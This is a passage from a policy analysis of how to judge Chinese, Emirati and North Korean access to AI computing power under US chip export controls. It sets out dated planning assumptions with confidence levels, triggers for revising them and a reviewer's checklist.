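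Some people outside the chip industry agree with them. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls have mainly sped up the adoption of Chinese equipment and products. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* cites Huawei, which seemed headed for irreversible decline when it lost access to American technology in 2019 but then made rapid progress in replacing it.

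However, DW, the German broadcaster, notes that China had made chip self-reliance a goal years earlier, in its Made in China 2025 plan. An expert quoted by The Cipher Brief, a security news site, argues that the controls impose a large extra cost on Chinese AI even at current levels of smuggling. CFR adds that the controls have kept Chinese factories from moving to better manufacturing processes.

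After Washington allowed sales of the H200 to China, Beijing restricted imports of the chip to reduce its reliance on American technology. This is partial evidence against the idea that buying American chips keeps China dependent on them, because if it did, Beijing would have little reason to refuse them. CFR had dismissed China's earlier refusal of the H20 as almost certainly a negotiating tactic. That explanation looks weaker now that Beijing has also restricted the much better H200, though Beijing may still be bargaining.

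This evidence undercuts the claim that more sales would stop China's drive for self-reliance, but it does not refute the claim that the controls sped up that drive. The controls can hold back China's AI industry and still speed up the drive, and Geopolitical Monitor describes them as both delaying a Chinese AI industry and making it inevitable. Nobody has measured how much they sped it up. The chip shortage matters more for a six-month assumption, but a forecast for 2030 should allow for faster Chinese production.

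### The cost of being wrong

A planner who underestimates a rival may be surprised. CSIS warns that China could hide large clusters at sites that already use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, and that the United States might discover major advances one to two years late. Official estimates have already been far too low. CFR records that in June 2025 the US Department of Commerce expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei alone. Part of the gap may be chips that contained silicon made in Taiwan.

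Overestimating a rival wastes money and can feed an arms race. In the late 1950s American officials feared a "missile gap" because US intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. By September 1961 US intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own force. An exaggerated estimate of Chinese AI could similarly lead the Pentagon to field systems before testing them properly, and give China a reason to do the same.

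A simple calculation shows how much confidence a planner needs. Let *p* be the probability that the rival has the capability, *L* the loss if it does and the planner has not prepared, and *C* the cost of preparing. If preparation prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile when:

> *p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose preparation costs $1 billion and a surprise would cost $20 billion (both figures are invented). Preparation is then worthwhile if the probability of a surprise is above 5%. A planner who is 90% confident that the rival lacks the capability should still prepare, because the remaining 10% means an expected loss of $2 billion. But if preparing would provoke the rival into a build-up that costs the United States another $2 billion, the cost of preparation, *C*, rises to $3 billion and the threshold to 15%, so the same planner should hold off.

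### Three model assumptions

The confidence levels below are judgements, not the output of a statistical model. Each assumption lapses on its expiry date unless someone checks and renews it. The last sentence of each assumption states what planners should assume the actor can do, so that nobody mistakes a narrow claim for general reassurance.

**China**

> As of 5 December 2026, no Chinese developer, with or without state help, can train a new model on 500,000 H100-equivalents at one site, in China or abroad, for 90 days in a row. This assumption carries 90% confidence and expires on 5 June 2027. Planners should assume that Chinese developers can complete training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP and that China's armed forces can run existing models for many thousands of users.

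Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site goes up to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and only two other known Chinese sites are likely to be as large. The main risks are an undiscovered site and a rented cluster in Malaysia that is much larger than analysts think. Horinger's capacity has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a site with 141,000 H100-equivalents would take about a year to reach 500,000, so letting the planning assumption expire after six months leaves some margin.

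China's LineShine ranks first on the TOP500 but is equivalent to only about 20,000 H100s, even at 8 bits, so a planner who relied on the ranking might wrongly reject this assumption. A national share would mislead in both directions. China's 10% of the world's computing is over 4 million H100-equivalents, but it is divided among so many sites and owners that the total doesn't refute the assumption. The same 10% could make China look too weak to run military AI, which needs far less.

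**The United Arab Emirates**

> As of 5 December 2026, the government of the United Arab Emirates and the companies it controls cannot use 20,000 H100-equivalents for 200 days in a row to train a frontier model if the US government objects. Confidence in this assumption is 70%, and it expires on 5 March 2027. Planners should assume that the Emirati government could seize chips already running in the country and use them to run downloaded models.

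The United Arab Emirates probably has, or will soon have, enough hardware. CFR cites an American plan to sell it 35,000 Nvidia GB300s in 2025. If each is a little over twice as fast as an H100, they would provide almost 80,000 H100-equivalents. The assumption therefore depends on whether the country controls that hardware. A long training run needs maintenance, spare parts and skilled staff, and American companies could withdraw much of that support. The November 2026 rule also restored licence requirements for a group of countries that includes the Emirates, according to Morrison Foerster. Confidence is only moderate because seized chips would keep working and there is no reliable public count of the chips Emirati companies run themselves. The expiry date is early because large new sites are due to open.

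The TOP500 largely omits commercial data centres, so a planner using it could conclude that the Emirates lack hardware and overlook the question of who controls it. The ranking that put the country second in the world would lead the planner to overestimate its hardware, because the figure probably included unbuilt sites. Even an accurate national share of computing power would not show who could stop a training run.

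**North Korea**

> As of 5 December 2026, the North Korean government and groups working for it cannot use 20,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days in a row, at home or abroad, to train a new language model. This judgment carries 95% confidence and expires on 5 December 2027. Planners should assume that North Korea and these groups can run a downloaded model on at least one eight-chip server and can use commercial models through false or stolen accounts.

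A cluster of this size would need 14 megawatts for the chips alone, and North Korea is short of electricity. Renting one would also be difficult, because the November rule covers data centres that serve North Korean companies. Morrison Foerster notes that putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the licence requirement. A front company could hide the customer's nationality, but it would have to do so for a very large order over three months.

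North Korea has no machine on the TOP500 and almost none of the world's AI computing, which fits the claim about training. But its hackers have already used American models running on American chips, so a planner who relied only on the computing figures would wrongly conclude that North Korea cannot use good AI.

### When to revise them

An expiry date guards against an assumption gradually becoming outdated, but some events warrant an earlier review. The last column lists suggested triggers, set well before the point at which the China assumption would fail.

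| Event to watch | Position in early December 2026 | Review the assumption if |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of approved H200s | Reportedly about 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong | Beijing allows bulk imports, or one company receives more than 50,000 |
| First licences under the November rule | Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get one | BIS approves or refuses a large data centre with Chinese customers |
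| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | CXMT expected to start 30,000 wafers a month by the end of the year | Output differs from this by a third or more |
| Growth at known data centres | Horinger projected to reach 104,000 H100-equivalents | Any Chinese site passes 250,000 |
| New model releases | The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind | The lag falls below one month or rises above six |

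The H200 shows why the schedule uses deliveries rather than approvals. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US official, told Congress that very few of the approved chips had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). In November AsiaOne carried a Reuters report that around 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

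That last figure is uncertain. At $25,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $15 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales of such chips to China for the quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold or the figure is too high. If the figure is right, releasing the chips would raise the total inside China by about a fifth. The release could happen quickly, because US export law already treats Hong Kong as part of China. Nvidia's halt to shipments may not last either. The interim chief executive who announced it gave no reason, and the board reinstated Huang six days later, according to Occhino (2026), in *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him*.

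If BIS refuses a licence under the November rule, analysts should lower the estimate of rented computing only if the customer loses access. The rule may change, since BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold.

Analysts should look for finished memory chips as well as factory capacity. Geopolitical Monitor reports that CXMT is developing newer kinds of high-bandwidth memory with dated lithography machines, so many of its wafers may not yield usable memory. Satellite images of data centres are more direct evidence, but only for sites that analysts already know about.

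A new model is weak evidence of how many chips its developer has, because distillation and better methods can also improve a model. It is much stronger evidence of what other actors can do. If a Chinese company publishes a better open-weight model, North Korea can download it the same day without acquiring any new chips.

### A reviewer's checklist

1. Does the assumption name an actor, a task, an amount of computing, a length of access and a date?
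2. Does it give a confidence level and an expiry date that has not passed?
3. Does the measure suit the task, or does the argument rest on a supercomputer ranking or a national share?
4. Are the chips running, or has someone only approved, ordered or announced them?
5. Does the count include domestic, smuggled and rented chips, each only once?
6. For a training claim, how large is the biggest single site the actor can use?
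7. Who could cut off the computing, and how soon would that matter?
8. Would the conclusion survive if the hidden supply were at the top of its range?
9. Do the people behind the main evidence profit from the conclusion, and does anyone without that interest agree?
10. Is the confidence high enough, given the cost of being wrong in either direction?
11. Which event would prove the assumption wrong, and who is watching for it?
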